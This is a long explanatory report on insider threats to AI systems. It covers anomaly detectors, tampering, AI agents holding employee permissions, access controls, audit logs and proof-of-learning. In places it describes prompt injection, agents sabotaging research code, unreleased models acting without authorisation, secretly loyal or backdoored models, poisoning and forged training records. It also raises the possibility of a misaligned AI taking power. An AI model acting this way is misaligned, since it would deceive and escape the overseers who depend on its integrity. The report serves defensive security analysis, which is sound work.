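Nuclear facilities have all these problems, because the rare target to be detected there is an insider. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, cites earlier work which found that insiders carried out or assisted virtually all the nuclear thefts whose circumstances are known. The report reviews AI tools that might help, including systems that check identity documents, look for signs of drunkenness or fatigue, and check records of nuclear material for discrepancies.

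The tools most relevant here learn each employee's normal behaviour and report departures from it. *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, 2020), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes programs that track which files people open and download, when they use USB drives, and when they enter and leave buildings. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) presents the views of 15 experts from US national laboratories on priorities for AI. Many ranked insider detection highly, and they cited the 2014 sabotage of the Belgian reactor Doel-4 as evidence of the limits of badge records and security cameras.

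Baweja, Barr and Murphy mention an algorithm that classified suspicious activity in a simulated research reactor with 99% accuracy, but warn that even an algorithm this accurate can fail when the event is rare. Suppose a detector judges each of a site's 2,000 employees every day, and is right 99% of the time whether or not the employee is preparing a theft that day. It will raise about 20 false alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. If one insider spends ten days of the year preparing a theft, the detector will probably flag all ten, but they will make up only 0.14% of the year's alerts. In Mitroff and Biggs's game, players missed most items that were this rare. Security analysts can spend longer on each alert than a player spends on a picture, but they have to review alerts every day for years, and most will never see a real case.

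For this reason, Baweja, Barr and Murphy oppose using AI to predict who will become an insider threat. They would use it only to inform trained staff, who make the judgement. They doubt that systems which score an employee's general trustworthiness can perform well enough, because there are so few known cases to learn from, an obstacle they call "potentially insurmountable". Human oversight is sensible, but it relies on the same people who may trust the machine too much. Pluff and Nair make this point about nuclear operators in *Don't Blame the Robots*, a paper mainly about racial and other biases in AI.

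### Who can tamper with the detector?

Eggers and Sample warned in 2020 that an attacker could hide an insider's suspicious behaviour by poisoning the detector's training data or altering its live inputs. They list insiders as one of five routes into a nuclear site's AI systems, alongside wired networks, wireless networks, portable devices and suppliers. They found no study that ranked the risk of such attacks, and considered simpler attacks much more likely at the time.

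Several people at a nuclear site would have the access needed to tamper with the detector. An administrator who maintains the activity logs could delete entries before the detector reads them. Eggers and Sample cite official US guidance for electric utilities, which acknowledges that attackers can change or delete the data in security-monitoring systems and change how those systems analyse it. An engineer who trains the detector could include an accomplice's suspicious behaviour among the examples of normal activity. Employees without technical access also influence the training data, because the detector learns what is normal from their behaviour.

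A security analyst may have the easiest route, since she closes alerts and may also set the detector's sensitivity. Baweja, Barr and Murphy recommend making sensitivity adjustable and recalibrating it regularly as threats and experience change. A site with 20 false alarms a day would need to adjust it. But a dishonest analyst could then make the detector less sensitive and give her workload as the reason, much as U.S. Bank's staff did when they limited alerts. The researchers also recommend that several people review each alert, which makes it harder for one analyst to hide an alert but doesn't help when the detector never produces one.

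Tampering can also produce false accusations. An insider might alter the data so that the detector flags an honest colleague who has become suspicious of him. The same researchers warn that someone could manipulate a system for detecting drunkenness or fatigue to make allegations against an individual. They want a separate method, such as the site's existing fitness-for-duty tests, to confirm every such result. They also want traditional observation to continue alongside AI, with regular exercises to maintain the skills. A supervisor who knows an employee well may notice something that sensors don't record, and an insider can't change what she noticed by editing a log.

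Whoever runs the detector is an insider too. An administrator who receives alerts about their own actions can close those alerts. A separate team has to receive them and keep its own copy of the logs, or there will be no independent check on the people best able to disable the detector.

### AI agents with an employee's permissions

AI developers increasingly let agents write code and run experiments. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

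Both companies sell such agents and reported these figures themselves. OpenAI's figure is also hard to interpret without a starting point. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but the current share could still be small. Neither figure shows how often a human checked the agents' work or who decided what they should do.

An agent working through an employee's account can usually change whatever the employee can. At the bank, a researcher's agent could edit the training code and hyperparameters, even if she had only asked it to draw a chart. The log would record its actions under her name. If the loss weight in the settings file changed from 81 to 18, an investigator might not be able to tell whether she typed it, told the agent to do it, or knew nothing about it. She could blame the agent in any of these cases, just as the complaint handler could blame the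 model. A separate account for the agent would distinguish its actions from hers in the log, but the log still would not show who gave the instruction.

An agent may also follow instructions from someone who isn't authorized to give them. Language models receive both their user's request and the documents they read as text, and don't always distinguish between them. Instructions hidden in a web page or a comment on a data file can therefore redirect an agent. This attack is called prompt injection.

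This matters for insiders because it can combine the access of people who are supposed to be separate. Let *W*(*p*) be everything a person *p* can change, and *W*(*a*) everything an agent *a* can change. If the agent reads any text that the person can write, the person may be able to reach

*W*(*p*) ∪ *W*(*a*)

instead of *W*(*p*) alone. A contractor at the bank might have permission only to label payments and leave comments about them. If a data engineer's agent reads those comments while cleaning the training data, the contractor may be able to influence the whole dataset. The agent will not obey every such comment, but the table of roles at the bank no longer gives a firm limit on what a contractor can do. The bank would also have to list what each agent reads.

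An AI agent can cause harm without any malicious person behind it. Transformer reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which unreleased models had acted without authorisation, one of which affected another company. The article also argues that a capable model could sabotage research code by slightly changing numbers or burying inconvenient results. That is a prediction, but auditors of sabotaged safety projects have already found it hard to catch human experts doing the same thing. Transformer also warns that a malicious employee with access to internal models that lack the usual safeguards could get help that the public version would refuse.

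### Reviewing what agents write

Anthropic's 80% figure doesn't show how much extra work its reviewers have. Suppose a team wrote 100 code changes a week before it had agents, and reviewers spent 30 minutes on each, or 50 hours in total. If agents now write 80 of those 100 changes, review still takes 50 hours. But if people still write 100 and agents add another 400, agents also write 80% of the changes, and spending 30 minutes on each takes 250 hours. If reviewers still have only 50 hours, they can spend six minutes on each change.

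At 500 changes a week, the team produces 26,000 a year. A single malicious change would be about 0.004% of them, much rarer than the rarest group of items in the game. Reviewers would also see thousands of sound changes from the same agent before a bad one, which would encourage them to trust it. If the agent writes a summary of each change, a tired reviewer may read only the summary.

The team could have a second agent review the code. This would save time, and earlier experiments suggest that AI auditors find somewhat different flaws from human ones. But if the reviewing agent uses the same model as the agent that wrote the code, both may miss the same flaw. If they also read the same file of standing instructions, an insider who can edit that file can influence both.

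Agents can also undermine two-person approval. Suppose the bank gives its agents their own accounts and requires a second account to approve every change. A researcher can tell an agent to write a change and then approve it herself. The log will list two accounts, but only one person has made a decision. The rule works only if the bank counts the person who instructed the agent as the change's author.

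### Is an agent an insider?

The paper on misaligned AI calls an agent an insider. The argument for doing so is that an agent with an account has enough access to damage the system, and an insider doesn't need a motive. The label is also useful in practice, because a company that treats an agent as an insider will ask which files it needs and who checks its work. Otherwise, the company may think of the agent as another piece of office software and give it an employee's full permissions.

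CISA defines an insider as a person, and many measures against insiders work only on people. A company can't interview an agent's former employers or deter it with the threat of lost wages or prison. Agents that run on the same model are also more likely to misbehave together than employees are. If one employee in a thousand would sabotage a project, a team of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no saboteur. But if 100 agents run on a model that misbehaves in certain circumstances, all 100 may do so when those circumstances arise.

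The label could also shift blame away from people. An employee who misuses an agent would like his employer to see it as a rogue colleague, and a manager who gave it too much access might too. The label is useful for deciding what an agent may do, but a named person should still answer for what it does. ByteDance held its former intern responsible for interfering with a colleague's jobs, although the intern later said that GPT wrote the program.

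## Which access controls limit what one insider can do?

To protect its fraud model from an insider, the bank can decline to hire her, block her account from the file she wants to edit, require a colleague to approve her change, or undo the change later. Each of these controls leaves some route open, and much of the published advice on them is meant to prevent theft, which calls for somewhat different measures than preventing tampering does.

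### Guidance written to prevent theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts to explain how an AI company could stop thieves from copying a leading model's parameters. It lists 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 adds most operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 adds most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5.

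Level 2 consists mainly of good industry practice, and RAND warns that insiders remain one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts the leading AI companies at about level 3. The companies reportedly admit that they can't defend against insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service, which is consistent with that rating because RAND covers defence against state agencies at levels 4 and 5. The commentary also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which a contractor's access let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Level 3 denies outside services any access to the parameters, but the group may only have sent requests to the model, without reaching its parameters.

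RAND left tampering out of the study's scope, but several of its measures carry over.

| RAND's measure | Against theft | Against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the parameters, for instance to 1% of the model's size a year | Makes copying a large model very slow | Useless, because a saboteur sends data in, and a changed setting may be two characters long |
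| Let at most 100 people run their own code on the parameters with limited output, 50 work with them on an isolated network, and 20 make copies | Leaves fewer potential thieves | Works if the company also limits who can make changes |
| Require two people to approve changes to sensitive code | Protects the software that guards the parameters | Works if the rule also covers data, parameters, prompts and thresholds |
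| Compare security software regularly with a read-only reference copy | Reveals weakened defences | Reveals later edits if the company extends it to the whole system, but not tampering that came before the copy |
| Make changes to the code that controls access wait at least 24 hours (level 4) | Stops a thief with two employees' laptops from proposing and approving a change overnight | Gives honest colleagues time to notice a bad change |

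Later work pays more attention to tampering. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a US national effort to protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns level 5 into a standard. Its *Threat model* chapter lists, among the assets that need protection, inputs that someone could use to poison a model, and *Security architecture* sets out five tiers of sensitivity with graduated vetting of staff. RAND's successor study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), is about keeping research secrets. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) concludes that tampering still has no equivalent of RAND's 2024 framework, which maps threats and sets graded levels of defence. A company that wants to stop sabotage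 by its own staff therefore has to adapt advice written for other purposes.

### Vetting, narrow access and expiry dates

Vetting could block every kind of tampering by keeping the bank from hiring someone who would do it. At level 3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to parameters or other sensitive systems. But a background check can't find a motive that develops later. Tian's quarrel at ByteDance was over how his team shared its machines, so no check before his internship could have found it. A coerced insider may also have a clean record.

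The repeated screening is meant to catch such later changes, but colleagues may notice them sooner. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That figure is of limited use unless we also know what share of honest employees behave in ways that worry somebody.

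Once the insider has a job, the bank can apply least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. A payment reviewer doesn't need to open the training data, and a data engineer doesn't need to edit the decision threshold. Least privilege would have stopped Wang's deletion, but it can't stop tampering that uses access the task requires. For example, a labeller must be able to write labels, and a researcher must be able to set the loss weight that turns 81 into 18.

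The roles also have to be narrow. RAND's level 1 includes least privilege, but with only a few roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. At the bank, a single engineering role would give the data engineer, the researcher and the evaluator the same access, so any of them could alter the data, train a model on it and approve the result.

Access can also be limited in time. Under RAND's level 3, nobody has permanent access, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend "just-in-time" access, which an employee receives for a particular job and then loses. Suppose a risk manager adjusts the bank's threshold twice a month and needs an hour each time. Replacing her permanent access with one-hour permissions would cut the time her account can change the threshold from 720 hours a month to two. This protects well against stolen passwords and against former employees' old accounts, like Lü's.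 It does little to stop a manager who requests access for a genuine reason from making a second change while she has it, unless the permission covers only the exact change she requested.

### Dividing the work

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can make a sensitive change alone. A bank might bar the person who trains a model from testing it, and the person who sets the threshold from choosing which payments an auditor checks. At U.S. Bank, the employee who managed the monitoring software also prepared its validation, which separation of duties forbids.

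Dividing the work between people catches tampering only if the second person's job would reveal it. An honest evaluator will notice a model that misses a quarter of all fraud, but will probably approve one that misbehaves only when a rare trigger appears in the input. Very small teams don't have enough people to divide the work.

A company can also divide a job between people over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compulsory holidays and job rotation at the fourth of their five levels, because irregularities tend to surface when the usual person is away. The bank's dishonest reviewer records one merchant's ten daily frauds as legitimate. If she takes two weeks off during the 100 days that supply the training data, 86% of the labels for those frauds will still be false, which is enough for her scheme to succeed. But her replacement will report about 140 frauds at a merchant that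 had apparently had none. To catch this in time, somebody has to compare the two periods before the next retraining.

### Approving code, data, prompts and thresholds

Programmers keep code in a shared repository, which can hold separate versions called branches. No one can edit a protected branch directly, and a change is added only after it has passed the required tests and approvals. If the bank trains only from a protected branch, a researcher can't quietly add a second goal to the loss code. She can still edit files outside the repository, such as the installed copy of PyTorch. Tian's colleagues say they found theirs altered.

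Two-person approval doesn't stop an insider who can bypass it. RAND insists that nobody should be able to do so through a "force submit" button, by opening the files directly, or through a software flaw. According to xAI, someone bypassed its review of prompt changes in May 2025.

RAND applies the rule to sensitive code. Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning the main way to tamper with large AI models, so a company that reviews only its code remains exposed to it. Extending the rule beyond code is difficult because approvers can't inspect everything equally well. An approver can read a prompt in a few minutes but may not foresee how a harmless-looking phrase will affect the model. To judge a change to a threshold, which is a single number, an approver needs to see how many more frauds the bank would miss for each region and type of customer.

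Nobody can read the bank's 100 million training payments, so the person who approves a new dataset has to rely on a summary of what changed. If the summary gives only the total, 850 altered labels will look like routine corrections, but a count by merchant will show all 850 beside one name. The person who approves new parameters can't review them by reading them. She can check that the file came from an approved training run and that the model passed its tests, but she has to trust the run and the tests themselves.

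A waiting period such as RAND's 24 hours would give more colleagues time to review each change, but it would also delay removing a harmful prompt. The bank could waive the wait for anyone restoring the last approved version.

### How much does a second person help?

The benefit of a second approver depends on how many people have write access and how likely they are to be malicious. Nobody knows the true rate, so the following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of being malicious. Then

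P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)

If each person has a *p* = 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, a group of 200 has an 18.1% chance of containing at least one malicious person but only a 1.75% chance of containing at least two. For a group of 20, the chances are 2.0% and 0.02%. Requiring two people for every change would reduce the risk about tenfold in the large group and a hundredfold in the small one, if honest approvers never missed anything.

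Both assumptions are too optimistic. Malicious people are not independent, because they recruit friends, share a grievance or work for the same foreign agency. Suppose a malicious person who would otherwise be alone finds an accomplice in the group one time in five. Honest approvers also miss things. RAND's study gives no rate for this, but the auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment missed most of the planted flaws, so it is not pessimistic to assume that approvers miss half of all malicious changes.

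| Chance that somebody can get a malicious change through | 200 people with write access | 20 people with write access |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| Two-person approval, independent insiders, perfect approvers | 1.75% | 0.02% |
| The same, but a lone insider finds an accomplice one time in five | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Independent insiders, but approvers miss half of malicious changes | 9.9% | 1.0% |
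| Accomplices and imperfect approvers together | 11.6% | 1.2% |

On these numbers, cutting write access from 200 people to 20 helps much more than adding an imperfect approver. A company that can do only one of the two should probably cut access. The table also overstates the benefit of approval because it assumes the insider tries only once. If approvers miss half of her changes and she tries three times, at least one gets through 87.5% of the time. She can call each rejected change a mistake, so the bank should count rejections as well as approvals.

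An insider is less likely to have a change approved by an accomplice if the system picks the approver at random. In a group of 200 with two conspirators, a change from one has a 1 in 199 chance of going to the other, and otherwise goes to an honest colleague. But that colleague may know nothing about that part of the system and approve the change out of politeness. A bank could draw only from the few people who understand the code, though this makes conspirators more likely to be paired.

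### Sealed training runs and quick reversals

To guard against tampering, an isolated training environment must be a group of machines that nobody can log in to during a run and that accept only approved code, data and settings. This would block edits to an installed library, unapproved changes to the order of examples, and a program that stops a colleague's jobs. A poisoned example or a bad loss weight would still get through if it had already been approved. Whoever builds the environment can also tamper with it before closing off access.

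Isolation designed to prevent theft can leave a model open to tampering by insiders. One of RAND's options lets engineers run any code they like on the parameters, as long as they work on a network with no outside connections and can't carry storage devices in or out. These restrictions would make the parameters hard to steal, but an engineer could still use her access to alter them.

If all these controls fail, the bank can roll back to an earlier version. Rollback works best for prompts and thresholds, because changes to them take effect immediately and leave the rest of the system unchanged. xAI could reverse both of its prompt changes after people complained. The speed of the rollback hardly matters when tampering is slow and subtle. If an altered model lets through ten extra frauds a day and the bank takes 30 days to notice, restoring the old model in an hour instead of a day prevents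 only ten frauds out of about 300.

The old version must also be sound. If an insider planted a backdoor three versions ago, going back one version won't remove it, and false labels left in the training data will corrupt the next model too. An insider can also tamper by rolling back, since a model from last year won't detect this year's frauds. The bank should therefore limit who can restore old versions. It should also keep its backups under an account that the people who run the live system can't use, so that someone like Wang can't delete both copies.

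### Insiders who can waive the rules

The controls described so far assume that a colleague can refuse. An executive seldom needs write access, because she can order somebody else to make a change, choose who approves it, or declare an emergency that suspends the controls. This is tampering if she exceeds her authority or hides the change from people who are entitled to know, as U.S. Bank's officials hid the caps on alerts from their regulator. A change she makes openly and within her authority isn't tampering, though it may be bad policy.

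*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the most extreme version of this danger. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only them. They could give AI systems secret loyalties, which would let the systems pass their tests and later act for one person. Or they could keep the most powerful models to themselves.

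Access controls bear most directly on the second possibility, because somebody has to build the loyalty into the model. Suppose that takes ten employees, and each independently has a 50% chance of exposing the plan. The chance that the plan stays secret is then about 0.1%. If AI agents do the work of nine of those employees, it rises to 50%. Real employees influence each other and may fear for their jobs, so this calculation can't establish the odds at an actual company, but it illustrates why automation worries people who study this problem.

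*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, offers some evidence that secret loyalties aren't purely hypothetical. Researchers can already train simple ones into openly available models, and audits that only question the model miss them. The paper also cites a leading model in public use that systematically looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though that behaviour alone doesn't show that anyone ordered it. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models aren't intelligent and independent enough to scheme on someone's behalf across many situations, but they expect this could change soon.

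Some replies are more optimistic. *Secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the problem "very tractable" and expects the main obstacle to be getting companies to adopt countermeasures that already exist. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that defenders have structural advantages. A follow-up, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, says a well-defended company would prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model or its prompt for another, audit the trained model, and keep tamper-proof records of all its training data.

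These are mostly the same measures that stop a junior saboteur, but they are weaker against an executive, who may control the people who run them. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends "zero-trust" rules for access to the training pipeline, under which the system checks every request, including those from executives. But a chief executive who can dismiss the head of security can probably get the system reconfigured. RAND's level 4 only partly addresses this problem. It gives the security team a veto over decisions that weaken security, and it includes instructions for staff on how to go outside the company to report suspicious access, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved.

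Davidson and colleagues also propose measures that no single executive could waive. AI companies would share their most advanced systems with several other parties, and governments would buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model could not control everything. But sharing systems more widely conflicts with some of RAND's advice, because it gives more people a chance to misuse or steal them.

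A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who relies on AI to seize power is also at risk. They can't easily use other people to keep the AI under control, so a misaligned system could more easily take power for itself.

### What the controls cost

The most obvious drawback is slower research. Suppose a researcher tunes a model by trying one setting after another, and each training run takes four hours. An automated series could try six settings a day. If each run had to wait 24 hours for approval, each trial would take 28 hours, seven times as long. The bank can avoid most of this delay by letting researchers experiment freely on copies and applying the strict rules only to the run that produces the live model.

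The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about whether strict access controls are worthwhile. In the 2024 study, some said that parameters can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called so large a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. In the 2026 study, the experts mostly accepted that strong measures would be effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the expense in a particular organisation.

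Some of the most expensive measures would do little against tampering. The upper levels in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study include restrictions on foreign travel, a duty to report personal relationships, reviews of employees' social media, and living quarters on site. These may prevent employees from giving away secrets, but a saboteur can tamper with a system without leaving her desk. Dividing staff into sealed compartments, the study's central recommendation, could make tampering easier to hide, because fewer people would see any given piece of code or data. A company worried about both leaks and tampering might let many employees read changes to code and data but allow only a few to make them.

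Monitoring software can wrongly flag honest employees, who may then have to explain why they worked late or opened an unusual file. Employees who expect to be treated as suspects may also stop reporting their own mistakes, and the company would then lose its easiest way to learn about accidental errors.

Suspicion can also fall on people because of their nationality, particularly after cases such as Ding's and Alfozan's. Suppose 40 of the 200 people with write access come from a rival country, and pressure from its intelligence service gives each of them a 1 in 200 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 1,000 for each of the others. The chance that at least one of the 200 is malicious is then about 30%. Removing access from all 40 halves that to 15%, but on average 39.8 of them are honest. If the bank instead cuts write access to 20 people with the same mix of nationalities, the chance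 falls to 3.5%, and nobody loses access because of their nationality. An intelligence service could also get around a nationality rule by recruiting someone else. The rule would probably have missed both Tian and Wang, who worked for Chinese companies in China.

Of these controls' drawbacks, companies may be most tempted to ignore the harm to whistleblowing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protection for whistleblowers at their second level. At the fourth, they add reviews of what employees publish and "canary traps", false details planted in documents to trace leaks. These traps expose an employee who passes a document to a regulator as well as one who passes it to a competitor. The public knows about Meta's thresholds for banning fraudulent advertisers only because Reuters obtained internal documents.

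Nobody appears to have measured how many such disclosures strict security prevents. Losing them would matter most when the insider is an executive, because an employee who refuses an order and reports it may then be the only control left. A confidential channel that ends with the security team won't help that employee if the team answers to the executive.

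## What can audit records prove about how a model was made?

A bank can still catch an insider who gets past its access controls if it has a record of her change that she couldn't edit. Good records can prove that a file hasn't changed since a certain step and show which account or machine attested to that step. They can't prove that whoever made the record told the truth.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

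A hash function turns a file into a short, fixed-length string called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the file contains one setting or 100 million payments. The same file always has the same hash, but changing 81 to 18 in a settings file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an auditor can use the hash to check whether a dataset is the approved one, though not to find out what changed if it isn't.

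A hash gives little protection if an insider can replace both the file and the hash stored beside it. A digital signature on the hash solves this problem, because she can't sign a new hash without the secret key. But a signature identifies a key, not the person who used it, and it covers only what happens after signing. If she corrupts a model before an honest colleague signs it, the signature will still be valid, and servers that check it will accept the corrupted model.

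An append-only log is a list of events to which people can add entries but whose existing entries they can't change or remove. One way to enforce this is to build the hash of each entry into the next. If *eᵢ* is the latest event and H the hash function, the log stores

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*)

Altering event 40 changes its hash and every hash after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the bank has to regularly send the latest hash to someone he doesn't control, such as an external auditor. If the bank does this every hour, he can rewrite at most the last hour of the log without contradicting the auditor's copy.

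An attestation is a signed statement, checkable by others, that a person or machine carried out a given step on given inputs. For example, a training platform might attest that it ran code A on dataset B with settings C and produced model D, identifying each of the four by its hash.

### One release, from payments to threshold

Suppose the invented bank releases version 12 of its fraud model and records every step.

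| Step | What the record contains | Who or what signs it | How an insider could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting payments | Hash of the raw payments, number of payments per merchant | Storage system | An administrator swaps the file before the system hashes it |
| Labelling | Each label, with the account and time | Labelling tool | A labeller marks frauds as legitimate |
| Preparing training data | Hashes of the raw and finished data, version of the cleaning code | Data platform | A data engineer deletes 900 frauds as "duplicates" |
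| Training | Hashes of the code, settings, data and model, and the seed | Training platform | An administrator edits an installed library that the record doesn't cover |
| Evaluation | Hashes of the model, test set and test code, and the scores | Evaluator | The test code skips frauds that the model missed |
| Approval | Hash of the model, names of the approvers | Both approvers | An approver signs without looking |
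| Deployment | Hash of the running model, threshold, exemption list | Live server | A manager gives a false reason for a higher threshold |

Every signature in the table could be valid even if version 12 lets the targeted merchant's frauds through. If labellers falsified 850 labels, all the later hashes would still match, because every later step did use those labels. The auditor has to compare the records with something the insider couldn't write to, such as customers' complaints, because comparing the records with each other wouldn't help, as Dong's experiment with false results showed. For the 900 deleted frauds, she could compare the merchant's payments in the raw data with those in the finished data.

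The records are more useful for finding where tampering happened. Suppose the merchant's frauds have correct labels in the labelling tool's record and false ones in the finished training data. Somebody must have changed the labels in between, so the auditor can concentrate on the few people with access to that step instead of questioning 50 labellers.

Many teams log their training runs in experiment trackers such as Weights and Biases. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) points out that these trackers typically hold only unauthenticated metadata, and proposes signed records for every stage of a model's life. Without authentication, a researcher may be able to enter a false value, such as 81 for a run that used 18.

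### Standards for builds, models and ingredients

The bank can use an existing format for these records. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for recording how software was built, and the bank can treat a training run as a software build. SLSA's Build track has three levels. Level 1 requires a record of how the build happened, which mainly helps with honest mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted platform to sign the record, to guard against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened platform, to guard against tampering during the build.

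Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification added a separate track for source code. In one of its examples, a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a change that sent cryptocurrency to the contractor. According to SLSA, two-person review could have caught the change.

The SLSA specification does not cover code quality or organisations that deliberately produce malicious software, though it can reduce insider risk within an organisation that the user trusts. It can therefore help protect the bank from a dishonest researcher, but not the bank's customers from an executive who controls the build platform. Records can also leave out part of the system. For example, hashes of the project's own code would not have revealed the alleged edits to PyTorch at ByteDance. A draft SLSA track for the build environment aims to detect tampering with the platform's core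 components.

With a related framework, in-toto, the bank would specify in advance who may perform each step and in what order. In-toto would then compare the signed statements with that plan. A model that skipped evaluation would fail the check, and so would one that the researcher evaluated herself if the plan required somebody else to do it.

Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a tool for signing finished models, developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF says the tool supports models of any format or size and several kinds of signing key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes one option, in which the user checks the signature against the signer's claimed identity and the service that confirmed it. Google promises that users can verify that a model is "exactly the model that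 was created by the developers", but a model will also pass this check if one of those developers planted a backdoor in it.

A bill of materials lists a product's components. Two software formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for machine learning that can list models, datasets and settings. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that marks whether each detail was declared, inferred or left unresolved. The distinction matters because an insider can leave a poisoned dataset off a list that relies on declarations. The paper also warns against automatically treating any of these records as proof that a system is safe or that a person with authority approved it.

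Evidence of adoption is patchy. SLSA's specification cites Google's internal controls and the Linux company SUSE as case studies, and Spoczynski and colleagues noted in 2025 that SLSA was starting to get some use in fine-tuning. HiddenLayer says that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, are adopting the OpenSSF standard, but all three companies helped to create it. The field is probably still "building towards tamper-proof ML metadata records", to quote the subtitle of *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry paper from the Coalition for Secure AI.

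### Rerunning parts of the training

All these records depend on the person or machine that signed them. If the training platform's administrator is the insider, the bank needs evidence that the recorded code and data really produce the recorded model. It could retrain the model and compare the two, but this doubles the cost of training, and the parameters may differ even if nobody tampered with them. Even with the same seed, different types of GPU add numbers in different orders, which affects rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000 if it adds from left to right, but as 1,010 if it adds the fours first.

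Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a cheaper check. The trainer saves the parameters at intervals, as checkpoints, and records which examples and settings led from each checkpoint to the next. A verifier chooses some of these segments, repeats the training from the first checkpoint of each, and accepts the segment if

distance(saved parameters, retrained parameters) ≤ ε

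The tolerance ε allows for differences between machines. Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model. They argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training the model.

Other researchers soon challenged that claim in papers such as *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). A forger can start from parameters already close to those of the finished model, or alter the training examples slightly so that each step moves towards it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a method that would suit an insider better. She could train on poisoned data, then replace those examples in the log with innocent ones that produce almost the same update.

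Even an unforgeable proof of learning would be a weak defence against a data engineer who uses the company's machines to train a model on poisoned data. Her proof would be valid, because it shows only that somebody did the work of training the model.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder test. The trainer has to prove which data produced the model, even if she has enough computing power to train it many times. One of their checks relies on memorisation. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they calculate

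*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on *d*

A model predicts examples it has just trained on better than examples it hasn't seen, and this advantage usually peaks at the next checkpoint. If the advantage doesn't jump where the training log places an example, the model probably didn't train on it then. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model, this check detected segments of training in which the trainer had secretly skipped as little as 5% of the data.

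Choi and colleagues also derive the starting parameters and the order of the examples from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the data changes both, so an insider can't arrange them to suit herself. This should also block the doctored random numbers in Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' backdoor proof. A researcher can still try many seeds and keep the best, because the method adds a number of her choice to the hash so that she can run several experiments.

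Secretly added data is harder to catch because the verifier can't test examples she doesn't know about. Retraining the affected segment would reveal the addition, but she has to find that segment first. The researchers acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments and can't yet detect backdoors that need little data or small changes to the parameters.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to audit training without allowing a tolerance for hardware differences. The trainer computes with extra digits, rounds after each operation, and logs which way she rounded values close to a rounding boundary. An auditor with a different GPU follows the log and gets exactly the same parameters. This worked for every pairing of three GPU types, on an image model and on GPT-2.

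The trainer and the auditor each store hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. If their final hashes differ, they work back down the tree to find the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints. A judge can then repeat the short stretch of training before that checkpoint to see who is right, which is especially useful when an employee denies tampering. But the auditor has to repeat the entire run, and for GPT-2 the rounding log is about 20 megabytes per step, or 200 gigabytes for 10,000 steps.

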